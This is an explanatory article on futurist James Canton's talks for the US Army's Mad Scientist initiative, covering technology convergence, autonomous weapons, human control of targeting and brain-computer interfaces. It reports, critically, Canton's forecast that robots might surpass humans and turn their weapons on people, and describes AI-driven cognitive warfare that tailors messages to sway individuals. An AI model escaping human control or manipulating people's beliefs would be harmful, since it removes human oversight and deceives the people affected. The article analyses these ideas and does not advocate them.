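# James Canton's talks for the US Army's Mad Scientist initiative on AI and future warfare

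## Who James Canton is and what he did for the Mad Scientist initiative

James Canton is an American futurist who forecasts technological and social change. He runs the Institute for Global Futures, a think tank in San Francisco. Between 2017 and 2025 he was a recurring guest of Mad Scientist, a US Army programme that collects outside views on future war through conferences, a blog, a podcast and writing contests. He spoke mostly about convergence, the claim that several technologies advancing together produce effects that none would produce alone, and in later years about brain science combined with artificial intelligence (AI).

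### The Mad Scientist initiative

The Army has run Mad Scientist twice. The first version lasted from 2000 to 2010 and ended because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*. By 2014 the US Army Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which was responsible for the Army's training and education, had begun to look further ahead again. It relaunched the programme in 2015 under its intelligence staff, known as the G-2. TRADOC's *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences* describes the first two events, in April and October of that year, as part of the G-2's continuous study of future conditions of war.

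At the start of 2018 the team had five people, a mix of civil servants and contractors, under Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer. Allison Winer, the deputy director, found the outside experts. Grubbs told GovCIO Media that most of the knowledge the Army would need lay outside the Department of Defense, and described the programme as a kind of virtual think tank. A May 2016 paper from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which promotes the service's interests, had given a similar reason for using outsiders, that they help an organisation get past its blind spots and groupthink. G.I. Jobs reported that by 2019 the team was part of both TRADOC and Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation headquarters.

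The Mad Scientist initiative began with themed conferences, usually co-hosted by a university or research institute. Organisers invited about 125 people to a typical event, and an average of 500 more watched online, since the sessions were unclassified and the livestream was open to anyone. The U.S. Army (2018) counted three major conferences in 2017: one on robotics, AI and autonomy with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, one on "the enemy after next" with a NASA research centre, and one on the battlefield of 2030 to 2050 with Georgetown University.

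The initiative's blog, the *Mad Scientist Laboratory*, opened on 9 November 2017 and reached its 500th post in August 2024. Its podcast, *The Convergence*, began on 15 January 2020 with an interview of the strategist Sean McFate (*Sean McFate*, 2020) and had reached episode 117 by September 2025, according to the podcast's listing.

The Army merged TRADOC with Army Futures Command to form the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), in October 2025 according to Soldier Systems Daily. The Mad Scientist initiative continued after the merger. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the initiative's new speaker series opened on 28 April 2026. The first speaker was Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory who had appeared on the same day of a conference as Canton nine years earlier.

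All of this contributes to the Army's picture of the "operational environment", its term for all the conditions, from technology to politics, in which its forces would have to fight. Mad Scientist devoted its April 2016 conference to one such environment, the very large city. AUSA cited a United Nations projection that 66 per cent of the world's people would live in urban areas by 2050. In a very large city, insurgents can hide among residents, some of whom may sympathise with them because of poor government. Commanders need to understand the population, vehicles need routes above and below ground, and bad water or sanitation can put soldiers out of action. A forecast of the operational environment tries to work out how each of these conditions will have changed in ten or thirty years. Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative at Army Futures Command, told the reporter behind the G.I.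 Jobs story that predicting how the Army would fight in the distant future was nearly impossible.

### Canton's career

Canton founded the Institute for Global Futures in 1990. The institute calls itself a think tank, but it is closer to a consultancy with a well-known principal than to a research institute with fellows and published studies. Its *About IGF* page lists fee-based keynote speeches by Canton, research services and strategy consulting for large companies, associations and governments.

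He has written three books for general and business readers: *Technofutures*, on how new inventions would change business; *The Extreme Future* (2006), on the trends he expected to reshape the world; and *Future Smart*, on how to manage such trends. Military audiences knew him before he became involved in the Army's programme. Paone's earlier article for an Air Force public affairs office, *Technology convergence could prevent war, futurist says*, already covered his convergence theme. It introduced him as a corporate and military adviser who had written *The Extreme Future*.

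Most of the remaining information about Canton comes from Canton himself. According to *James Canton, Ph.D*, the biography on the site of his Institute for Global Futures, he has advised three White House administrations and the National Science Foundation, held a senior fellowship at the Kellogg School of Management and served on an advisory council to Singapore's Economic Development Board. The biography does not name the administrations, the years or the subjects of the advice.

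The Army's biographies of Canton do not independently corroborate his own account. The speaker booklet for the 2017 conference, TRADOC's *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Autonomy* (2017), praises his "fascinating, informative, dynamic and entertaining keynotes" in the same words as his own site, and an intelligence staff is unlikely to have written that phrase itself. The booklet also calls him a former Apple Computer executive and an adviser to the Departments of State, Defense, and Health and Human Services. By 2023, the biography on the Army's podcast page also said he had advised the intelligence community and lectured at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Canton's own account lists a seat on the MIT Media Lab's advisory board in Europe, which the Army's booklet describes as an academic appointment. None of this is evidence that the claims are false, and advisory work for governments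 often leaves little public trace, but the claim that he advised the White House rests on his word.

The Army also calls him a "proclaimed Mad Scientist", a phrase it does not define on its podcast pages. The closest thing to a definition is in a 2016 Navy story by Kelley Stirling on DVIDS, the military's media service, about Garth Jensen, a Navy innovation director who had spoken at a Mad Scientist conference. Everyone invited to speak or sit on a panel officially received the title, and Jensen explained the name as a hook to interest big thinkers. A photograph by Diaz (2017), in *Carderock's 'Mad Scientist' tells Army how culture affects the future*, shows Thomas Greco, the head of TRADOC's intelligence staff, naming Jensen a Mad Scientist. If the practice stayed the same, the title shows that Canton took part, but not whether anyone had checked his forecasts.

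### His appearances

Canton's known contributions run from March 2017 to January 2025.

| Date | Occasion | Other guest | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | Talk at the robotics, AI and autonomy conference, Atlanta | None | Video |
| 11 April 2017 | Modern War Institute podcast, episode 23 | Jen Snow | Audio, 35 minutes |
| 16 October 2018 | Modern War Institute podcast, episode 62, apparently a reissue of episode 23 | Jen Snow | Audio, 35 minutes |
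| 24 April 2019 | Keynote at the conference on disruption, Austin | None | Agenda and announcement |
| 15 June 2023 | *The Convergence*, episode 79 | James Giordano | Audio, 60 minutes, and show notes |
| 2 May 2024 | *The Convergence*, episode 97 | James Giordano | Audio, 77 minutes, and show notes |
| 23 January 2025 | *The Convergence*, episode 109 | James Giordano | Audio, 67 minutes, and show notes |

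The first two entries concern the same talk. TRADOC's agenda, *Robotics, AI, & Autonomy* (2017), scheduled Canton for an hour at 8.30 on the second morning, under the topic "Convergence of future technology". The G-2's video channel has a recording under his name and that title in the playlist TRADOC's *Mad Scientist GTI Conference 2017* (2017), so he did speak. The host institute's notice, GTRI's *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017), confirms the conference dates of 7 and 8 March.

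About five weeks later the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, released the podcast *Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of War* (2017). The institute's editorial director, John Amble, interviewed Canton and Jen Snow, an Air Force major working on future studies for US Special Operations Command. In the accompanying post, the institute thanked Mad Scientist for its partnership and linked the podcast to the initiative's "recent conference" on robotics, AI and autonomy, which can only be the Atlanta event.

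*AI, Robots, and the Future of War* (2018), which the Modern War Institute put out eighteen months later, is probably the same conversation. The new post repeats the old description almost word for word, and the running times differ by only 32 seconds. Snow is a lieutenant colonel in the introduction but still "Maj. Snow" in the closing line. Anyone counting how often Canton made a given forecast should count the two episodes as one.

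Canton's most prominent role in the programme was his keynote on 24 April 2019. He opened a two-day conference at the University of Texas at Austin on "Disruption and the Future Operational Environment", with 45 minutes from 9.20, straight after welcomes from a deputy commander of Army Futures Command and the university's dean of engineering. The public announcement, TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Disruption and the Future Operational Enviroment* (2019), lists him first among the speakers, ahead of the former deputy secretary of defence Robert Work. The agenda, TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Conference* (2019), gives no title for Canton's talk. The session called "AI and Future Warfare" that morning was Work's, not Canton's.

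Canton first appeared on the podcast The Convergence four years later. All three of his appearances were with James Giordano, a professor of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University who also heads its neuroethics programme. The hosts called the pair the "James Gang" after the rock band. Episode 79, *One brain chip, please! Neuro-AI with two of the Maddest Scientists!* (2023), and episode 97, *Threat #49* (2024), dealt with AI and brain science.

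Episode 109 of The Convergence, *Ghosts in the Battlespace* (2025), covered unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term that replaced "UFOs", rather than AI. The two guests recommended a government-wide expert appointment, more openness about unclassified information that bears on public health and safety, and a standing committee of specialists from several fields to oversee investigations. These recommendations are sober, but the show notes open with a quotation claiming "We have craft that defy physics as we know it", which move at least a hundred times faster than anything humans can build. The notes also cite a preliminary assessment to Congress from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which covered 144 government reports, 80 of them involving more than one sensor. The office concluded that most of the objects were probably physical. That conclusion falls well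 short of the quoted claim, and the notes contain no other evidence for it.

Canton has no known appearances after January 2025, although the podcast and the events continued, and no known blog posts under his own name. A list of the blog's page addresses on a server at the University of California, Santa Barbara, runs to post 515, and none of the titles include his name. Posts 449 and 489 match the first two podcasts with Giordano. The list doesn't give authors, so Canton could have written a guest post whose title doesn't mention him. However, the page for episode 79 lists several written pieces by Giordano as further reading and none by Canton. His contribution seems to have been almost entirely spoken.

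### How good the record is

The recordings therefore matter more than usual, but they are uneven. The best source is the 2017 video, in which Canton speaks alone and at length.

Canton's 95-slide deck *Convergence 2030-2050* probably goes with it. The deck is marked for Mad Scientist, undated and hosted on a commercial server. The years in its title match the subtitle of the Atlanta conference, and a heading on "fake news" fits a date around 2017. The deck shows little of his reasoning because its text is almost all headings, such as "NeuroWars" and "Defense Bots", with no supporting figures or sources. Several slides advertise the institute and its trend-tracking product. One has a 2008 copyright line, so at least some of the material was years old when he presented it to the Army.

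Canton's 2019 keynote is even less well documented. TRADOC livestreamed the conference, but no recording of his session has turned up. The announcement gives the event's theme and the agenda gives his time slot, but neither describes what he argued.

The three episodes with Giordano offer nearly three and a half hours of audio, but their pages have no transcripts. Most readers will instead read the show notes, the Army's written summary, which credits "key insights" to the conversation as a whole. The line about craft that defy physics has no named speaker and could have come from either Canton or Giordano. The points about AI and the brain are even harder to attribute, because Giordano is the one with scientific training in that field and may well have raised them first. Unless someone has checked the audio, it is fair to attribute anything in the notes to both men together. The Army attached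 a disclaimer to each episode that the views expressed did not necessarily reflect those of the Department of Defense, the Army or TRADOC.

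## Converging technologies, robots and machine decisions in war

### What convergence means

Canton took up convergence long before the Army asked him to speak about it. The idea goes back to an effort in the early 2000s to bring together nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Roco and Bainbridge, two of its main advocates, defined convergent technologies as the "synergistic combination" of these fields. The New York Times reported that advocates planned to ask the Bush administration for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and described Canton as a technology consultant involved through the National Science Foundation. The article, which Canton keeps a copy of on his site, gives some outside support to his claim to have advised the foundation.

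"Convergence" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, used it both for rapid progress in several fields at once and for growing connections between those fields. In the first sense, faster processors and lighter batteries each have their own effect, and a forecaster can treat them separately. In Canton's sense, the technologies also have a joint effect, so anyone who predicts convergence has to say what that effect is rather than only list fast-moving fields.

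A strike on a mobile missile launcher shows how a joint effect can arise. The example is not Canton's, and its numbers are made up. Suppose the launcher stays in one place for 15 minutes and then drives off.

| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor passes over the launcher | 30 | 1 | Many cheap sensors |
| Someone finds it in the images | 20 | 1 | AI searches the images |
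| A commander decides to strike | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| The weapon arrives | 25 | 3 | An armed drone is already nearby |
| Total | 80 | 10 | |

Cheap sensors alone cut the total time from 80 minutes to 51, the drone alone cuts it to 58, and AI alone cuts it to 61. Even the best pair, sensors and the drone, takes 29 minutes, so the launcher gets away. With all three, the strike takes 10 minutes and the launcher is still there. In practice, sensors alone might even slow the strike, because analysts would have far more images to search.

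The commander's five minutes used to be a sixteenth of the total time and are now half of it, so anyone who wants a faster strike will try to shorten them next. This is how convergence leads to arguments about autonomy, a machine's ability to select and carry out actions without a human directing each one.

Five students at the Army War College tried to name joint effects more systematically in a study for the Mad Scientist initiative. In *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, Delcour, Duncan and colleagues (2020) started from 31 innovations they thought likely across eight fields and identified six convergences. One prediction, specific enough to check, was that AI, better batteries, 3D printing and soft materials would make small, stealthy robots possible by 2030. They also found that robotics, AI and autonomous systems gained most from advances elsewhere, while nanotechnology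 and neurotechnology mainly helped the other fields.

The study's writers were not experts in the technologies, and they listed intuition among their methods. They put the number of possible outcomes from 31 innovations at about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶, but that figure is 31³¹, the number of ordered sequences of 31 innovations with repeats allowed. There are 2³¹ − 32, or about 2.1 billion, different groups of two or more innovations. That is still too many to examine one by one, so the choice of six rests largely on the team's judgement.

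### What Canton told defence audiences

Canton made his boldest claim about convergence in August 2009, when Paone interviewed him ahead of an Air Force symposium. He predicted that "nano, bio, IT, neuro, quantum and robotics" would together form a "super-intelligence" formidable enough to avert war. He seems to have meant a group of very capable systems working together, and probably not a machine that outthinks people at everything, since he also said that robots did not need to be as intelligent as human beings.

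Canton also said that no human operator could extract meaning from an endless number of data streams, so the military needed AI and better displays to offer the operator decision options faster than a person could. He suggested looking for answers in video games, healthcare and finance.

On the later Modern War Institute podcast with Jen Snow, Canton spoke of "exponential convergence". The fields were now nano, bio, IT, neuro and quantum, overlaid with social, cultural, environmental and economic change. Including these wider changes makes the idea broader but much harder to test, because almost any change in the world could count as part of it. The two guests also discussed how armed forces could use inventions from hackers and hobbyists with little connection to governments. The institute's summary attributes only the phrase "exponential convergence" to Canton, so the point about hackers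 could be Snow's. Lee Grubbs, the initiative's director, told GovCIO Media that his team had been early in helping the Army understand these trends "and the convergence of them".

The slide deck that probably belongs to the 2017 talk ends with a more cautious claim than Canton made in the 2009 interview. On the summary slide he wrote that convergence would shape "the future threat and counter threat space of 2030-2050", without saying who would benefit. A slide near the end is headed "Preventing War: Strategic Influence". He may have moved from deterrence towards influence as the way to prevent war, but a heading is weak evidence for that.

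What he argued in the April 2019 keynote in Austin is unknown. TRADOC said afterwards that videos of all the presentations were on its YouTube channel, so a recording probably existed. It also published ten takeaways from the conference, which a trade site reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Top 10 Takeaways from US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative Meeting*. In short:

1. The Army has a chance to lead in unmanned and autonomous warfare, as it once did in fighting at night.
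2. Firm limits on AI and autonomy could speed up development by removing uncertainty, but rivals might not accept the same limits.
3. Soldiers have to trust AI before they can use it well, and officers need to learn its weaknesses earlier in their careers.
4. Space is getting crowded, and a single brigade combat team has more than 2,500 pieces of equipment that depend on satellites.
5. Forecasts of what is probable can help the Army decide what is necessary, provided that it can change its purchases quickly.
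6. The military may have to develop whole systems at once instead of separate parts.
7. Cheap and even disposable unmanned systems may serve better than a few expensive ones.
8. Joint projects with allies share costs and help forces work together.
9. The Army should learn from civilian organisations, including NASA and the teams that used robots after the Fukushima disaster.
10. Fake news and deepfakes are changing information warfare, and defending against them will take better algorithms.

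TRADOC credited none of these to Canton or any other speaker. Some match other people's sessions on the TRADOC agenda, such as a talk on technology forecasting by Troy Alexander of the Army Research Laboratory and one on space traffic by the engineer Moriba Jah and the lawyer Diane Howard. The tenth takeaway overlaps with a slide on "weaponized data" in Canton's deck, but fake news was a common worry in 2019, so the overlap is weak evidence that the takeaway came from him.

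Thirteen days after the keynote, Canton sat on a panel about strategic latency for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts. According to NSI's *Strategic Latency* (2019), Zachary Davis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used the term for the possibility that someone will use a new or old technology to shift the global balance of power. The technology may already be on sale, but the danger is latent until someone finds that use. Snow, another panelist, gave the malicious use of 3D printing as an example. Canton discussed trends in big data and AI, how people might exploit them, and what this meant for the intelligence agencies. The summary covers his contribution in one sentence and includes no specific forecast.

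The panel was presenting the book *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018), whose main conclusion is in tension with Canton's outlook. In 2009 he had called advanced technology "the key catalyst of strategic change on the planet". According to The Strategy Bridge's *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, the book's contributors concluded that strategy, culture and institutional change were the keys to understanding how commercial technology affects national security.

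### Whether convergence can prevent war

A futurist might be expected to argue that better foresight will prevent war. Foresight played only a supporting part in what Canton told Paone, through the systems that would help operators understand a situation sooner. His main argument was about deterrence:

1. Several technologies will converge into systems of overwhelming power.
2. The United States will build these systems faster and better than other nations.
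3. Rational governments will see that war against such power is futile, and the global market gives them a further reason to keep the peace.
4. Nations will therefore stop fighting one another and work together against violent groups that are not states.

The first premise is partly right, because technologies do combine into new military capabilities, as with the launcher. But the definition of convergence doesn't imply that the resulting power will be overwhelming or that one country will hold it. Sensors, software and small drones are commercial products, so a weaker army or an insurgent group can combine them too, which is the worry behind strategic latency.

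The second premise has a more serious problem. Canton called the result "a new MAD for the 21st century", after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear first strike would bring an equally deadly reply. MAD depends on both sides being able to destroy each other. The second premise holds only if the United States is far ahead, but in that case the destruction isn't mutual, and a rival that expects to fall behind has a reason to act before the gap widens. Canton acknowledged that a new arms race had begun, but Paone's article doesn't explain how the race would settle into a stable balance.

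Deterrence also depends on the other side knowing what it faces. Nuclear tests were hard to miss, but the quality of an AI targeting system is much easier to hide or exaggerate, so a government could start a war because it had misjudged its opponent's systems.

As for the third premise, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is strong evidence against Canton's forecast that nations would see the futility of fighting each other "in the near future". Russia then traded extensively with the rest of Europe, which bought most of its gas exports. Europe's economies were also closely linked in 1914. Trade probably gives governments more to lose from a war, but they sometimes fight anyway. Canton's defenders could reply that the technologies had not converged far enough by 2022, or that Ukraine did not have them. Those replies are fair, but they leave no date by which the forecast could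 be shown to be wrong.

The argument would still fail if it centred on foresight. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Schake introduced Lawrence Freedman's history of predictions about war as a study of why people "so frequently — and often spectacularly — got it wrong". Wes Spain of the Livermore laboratory, one of Canton's fellow panellists in May 2019, spoke about threats that had not developed as officials forecast. AI might improve this record, especially for short-range warning, but a warning is only useful if someone can act on it. The United States publicly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine weeks in advance, but the warning did not prevent it.

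A super-intelligence might also end war in a much less comforting way. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) considered whether a future AI could disrupt war itself. A "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order with no rival able to challenge it. Wars between states might stop under a singleton because no state would be free to fight one. Canton's new MAD also uses the word "super-intelligence", but it is a different forecast because it assumes that rival states survive and deter each other.

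Faster machine decisions can also start or widen a war. In the launcher example, somebody might use the commander's five minutes to notice that the "launcher" is a fuel truck, or to telephone the other side. If both armies remove that pause, each system responds to the other's last move before any person has understood it. Something similar happened in finance, one of the fields where Canton had suggested looking for ideas, nine months after his interview. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but two countries at war have no equivalent authority above them to stop the fighting.

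The best reply is that machines can give people more time to decide. Finding, identifying and reaching the launcher now takes five minutes, which leaves the commander up to ten of the fifteen minutes available, twice as long as before. Better sensors may also prevent a mistaken attack, and people under pressure make many errors even without AI. This reply works if commanders use the saved time to think. But each side also gains by shooting first, and an army that pauses for ten minutes may lose its launchers to one that pauses for one minute. The objection seems stronger than the reply when both sides have similar systems, unless they have agreed on limits or kept a reliable way to talk.

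### Robots and human control

Canton's claims about autonomy are hard to reconcile. He told Paone that robots would move from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous and would be able to "sense, analyze, authenticate and engage", but that humans would always be able to check their power. He said people should not be alarmed, although he expected a great debate because of the *Terminator* films.

He was less reassuring in an undated interview with Army Technology, a trade site. He said that within 20 years there would be "micro wars between robot armies", some autonomous and some under human control, and that robots would have "the full gamut of human capabilities". They would also be able to develop intelligence superior to that of humans. The "only danger", he said, was that they might one day turn their weapons on people. If that is possible, humans will not always be able to check them. The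 interview mentions Singularity University, which dates it to about 2008 or later, so the 20 years run out around 2030 at the earliest. By 2025 drones were already hunting other drones over Ukraine, which counts in favour of the forecast. However, the drones did not fight in place of soldiers, who died in very large numbers in the same war.

The Army's practice in late 2025 was closer to the more modest half of the 2009 interview. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, described exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and to recognise and nominate targets. A commander then looked at the information and decided whether to order fire. Army leaders described the aim as human decisions at machine speed, which is very close to Canton's call for systems that give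 an operator options faster than a person could. He deserves some credit for that, though he gave no date or design.

The exercises also showed that the Army was far from fielding robot armies. "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet," Heininger wrote. Colonel Chris Anderson, who managed data and AI projects for the Army's command networks, said that AI at the strategic level had almost unlimited storage and computing power, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Models also depend on incoming data, and the supply varies with a unit's combat conditions. Canton's 2009 description of super-systems made little allowance for these limits.

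A commander's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Canton promised that people would be able to check a robot's power, which could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person could switch the machine off. The Fort Carson arrangement is stricter because it requires approval for every strike, but a commander who receives a hundred nominations an hour has 36 seconds for each and may end up approving whatever the model proposes.

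Mark Bailey, another guest on *The Convergence*, raised a moral objection to autonomous weapons that would remain even if the machines made no mistakes. The usual moral case against them is that a decision to kill should belong to someone who understands what death is and can answer for the decision afterwards. A machine can do neither, however accurate it is. Defenders of autonomy reply that a more accurate weapon may spare civilians, and that the commander who sends it out can still be held responsible. The point about responsibility is convincing when the commander could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. It is much less convincing for the robots in Canton's interview with Army Technology, which would "learn and self-organise", because their commander might have no way of knowing whom they would attack.

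## Brain science combined with AI

Canton's two Army podcasts on AI with James Giordano, in June 2023 and May 2024, were about what the hosts called Neuro-AI, the combination of brain science and artificial intelligence. Without transcripts, the points in the Army's notes can only be credited to both men together, but much of the argument looks like Giordano's.

Giordano is a former naval officer who worked as an aerospace physiologist and research psychologist. He also sat on a panel that advised the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, on the ethics of neuroscience. After speaking at an earlier Mad Scientist conference, he told the Modern War Institute that the brain was in many ways "the new battlescape of the twenty-first century". He had already written about the 2023 episode's main policy themes. The Convergence's further reading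 for that episode includes his "China's Brain Trust: Will the U.S. Have the Nerve to Compete?" and work with Joseph DeFranco on how different cultures judge neurotechnology. The clearest trace of Canton is the phrase "exponential convergences of technologies" in the Army's introduction to the 2024 episode. Canton had talked about "exponential convergence" on the Modern War Institute podcast.

### How brain data and AI work together

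Grace Hwang, who helped organise a workshop on "NeuroAI", told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI*, that some people take the term to mean using AI to understand the brain, while others take it to mean applying principles from the brain to AI.

The most concrete case of AI applied to the brain is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records electrical activity in the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Some BCIs sit on the head and others require surgery. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a surgeon places two electrodes in the part of a paralysed man's brain that controls his arm, and a computer counts the impulses each one picks up per second.

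| What the man attempts | Electrode A | Electrode B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Rest | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Move left | 20 | 60 | −40 |

The man repeats these attempts while a program looks for a rule that links the counts to his intention. Here the rule is to subtract B from A and move a robotic arm right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. Real devices may have hundreds of electrodes and much noisier signals, so nobody could write the rule by hand. Machine learning finds it from examples instead.

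The rule also goes out of date. If electrode A starts to miss half the impulses, the score at rest becomes 20 − 40 = −20, so the arm drifts left while the man is doing nothing, and he has to recalibrate the device. AI is shortening that calibration, according to Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026). But AI can't fix an implant that has stopped working, and many fail after the first year because of weak signals or short battery life.

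It is less clear what brain science now does for AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes brain data as a strategic resource for training future AI models. Better data would help train the programs that interpret brain signals, but it wouldn't necessarily improve AI in general. MICrONS, a US intelligence programme, mapped a tiny piece of mouse brain partly to improve machine learning. In slides hosted by the National Academies, a scientist who worked on the project asked why it had not had a bigger impact on AI, and noted that building the most powerful models doesn't seem to require much guidance from recent neuroscience, especially from costly experiments.

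### Did SyNAPSE create neural networks?

According to the 2023 show notes, neural networks came out of a DARPA project called SyNAPSE, where the AI and brain-science communities first met. In fact, neural networks predate SyNAPSE by about 65 years.

The rule for the robotic arm is a neural network of the simplest kind. It multiplies each input by a weight (+1 for A and −1 for B), adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, published a mathematical model of neurons as threshold units in 1943, so work combining brain science and AI predates the term "artificial intelligence".

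| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts publish their model |
| 1958 | The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, with Navy funding, describes the perceptron, which learns its weights from examples |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers |
| 1988 | DARPA publishes its own study of neural networks |
| 2008 | DARPA starts SyNAPSE |
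| 2012 | A neural network running on graphics chips wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2014 | IBM presents the main SyNAPSE chip |

SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics) aimed instead to build hardware organised like a mammal's brain. The team included IBM, the research company HRL and several universities, as USNI News' *Thinking Weapons Are Closer Than We Think* (2013) reported. The brain's efficiency was the attraction. A rat's brain weighs no more than 2 grams and can run on the power of a Christmas-tree bulb, according to *The brain of new machine*. The project's 2014 chip had one million electronic neurons and 256 million connections between them, according to Wikipedia's *SyNAPSE* (2021).

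The guests may have meant that SyNAPSE brought the two communities together to work on brain-like chips, which would be a reasonable claim, and the Army's summary may have garbled it. But the mistake matters for their policy argument, because if one DARPA project had created neural networks, it would be strong evidence for large government programmes. The history of neural networks includes Navy money and DARPA's interest, but also decades of university work and graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

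### Military uses and the "new threat"

Giordano had set out the military uses two years before the first episode, in a paper for the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), in *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)*, divided the tools into those that assess the brain and those that affect it, while noting that some do both. The uses they discussed include:

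- drugs or brain stimulation from outside the skull to improve soldiers' performance
- interfaces that connect people to semi-autonomous vehicles such as drones
- biological and chemical weapons that act on the nervous system
- operations to influence how rivals think, feel and behave

Drugs have by far the longest record of military use. Bavarian soldiers took cocaine in the First World War, and German forces used amphetamines widely in the Second.

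Controlling drone swarms by thought is much further off than the commission's mention of control "at the speed of thought" suggests. The two-electrode device can only tell left from right. A richer signal would help, but the drones would still have to do most of the flying and coordinating themselves. The operator would mainly save the fraction of a second it takes to move a hand, and deciding what to attack usually takes far longer.

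The 2024 episode promised "a new threat that combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence". Its title, "Threat #49", is a pun on the James Gang song "Funk #49" and doesn't refer to a numbered list of threats. The Convergence's page for the episode doesn't define the threat, and the summary points it announces are missing. The introduction says only that big data, AI and the neurocognitive sciences are driving an era of "hyper-innovation", in which countries with whole-of-nation strategies will have the advantage.

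Judging from Giordano's other work, the threat was probably some form of cognitive warfare, the use of such tools to change what people believe or how they decide. DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) wrote in *Brain Scanning* that AI and neurotechnology could strengthen information warfare and "cognitive domain operations". An attacker could collect data on how people react to messages, train a model to predict which message would sway each person, send it, and use the response to improve the next one.

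None of those steps needs a brain implant, or even much neuroscience. An attacker can learn a great deal from what people click on, buy and share. Brain recordings might reveal reactions that people don't express, and Axios says companies might use them to study subconscious responses to advertising. But few people wear devices that could make such recordings, so for now AI and ordinary personal data probably account for most of the danger.

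### Whether the United States is behind

The guests argue that when one society forbids research or weapons on ethical grounds and a rival permits them, the rival can move faster. They say the United States may already be behind and needs bolder projects that unite government, industry and universities to catch up.

The evidence for the ethical gap is thin. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, found that China had no privacy or security regulations specific to neural data. The United States has no such federal law either, although Colorado, California and a few other states have passed their own. China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research in February 2024, and in 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui, who had created gene-edited babies. China does have limits, though outsiders can't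 easily tell how strictly it applies them, especially in military laboratories.

Animal research is a better example of the asymmetry. BCI developers rely heavily on tests in monkeys and other primates, and China has historically been the main source of primates bred for science. The US government is trying to move away from animal testing, partly for ethical reasons, and its laboratories already face a shortage of primates. The commission expects this to slow American work.

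Most of the other obstacles on the commission's list concern money and regulation rather than ethics. At least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main government source of money for neurobiology, has fallen by about half in three years. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, doesn't pay for implantable BCIs. The commission also warns that new neurological treatments have a 5.9 per cent chance of approval and take 11.1 years on average. But those figures come from a consultancy's report on drug development, and are a poor guide to implants, which are devices and go through a different process.

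Whether the United States is behind depends on what one measures. China is ahead in bringing implants to market. In March 2026 its regulator cleared NEO, a Neuracle device that helps people with spinal cord injuries move their hands. The health insurance authority gave it a billing code within 48 hours, according to Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race*. In September 2026 no American company had a comparable implant on sale. Paradromics, a US company developing a competing device, distinguishes BCIs that turn brain signals into outputs from implants that detect abnormal activity and respond with stimulation. American patients have had access to an implant of the second kind, for epilepsy, since 2013, so China was first only with the kind that produces outputs.

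The lead was predictable, and Kosal and Putney (2022) forecast in *Neurotechnology and international security* that China would probably adopt BCIs earlier, even though it had started its brain project later and with less money. In an article for The Cipher Brief, Putney emphasised how closely China's civilian brain research matched its defence plans. That explanation attributes the lead to coordination and doesn't require China to have looser ethics.

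The United States looks stronger in invention. Neuralink raised $600 million in 2025 and expanded its human trials to four countries. In a Hoover Institution interview, Chenjian Li said America excelled at "zero-to-one" breakthroughs, while China had traditionally been better at scaling them up with state support but was now investing in breakthroughs too. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, credited Chinese scientists with "measured success". Giordano himself wrote with DiEuliis in June 2025 that the United States still led in AI innovation.

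The 2023 warning has held up fairly well for commercial implants, since neither country had a comparable device on the market at the time. It remains unproven for military implants. DARPA and China's Central Military Commission have both put substantial money into the field (Ahmad, 2025), but public evidence doesn't show whose military programme is better.

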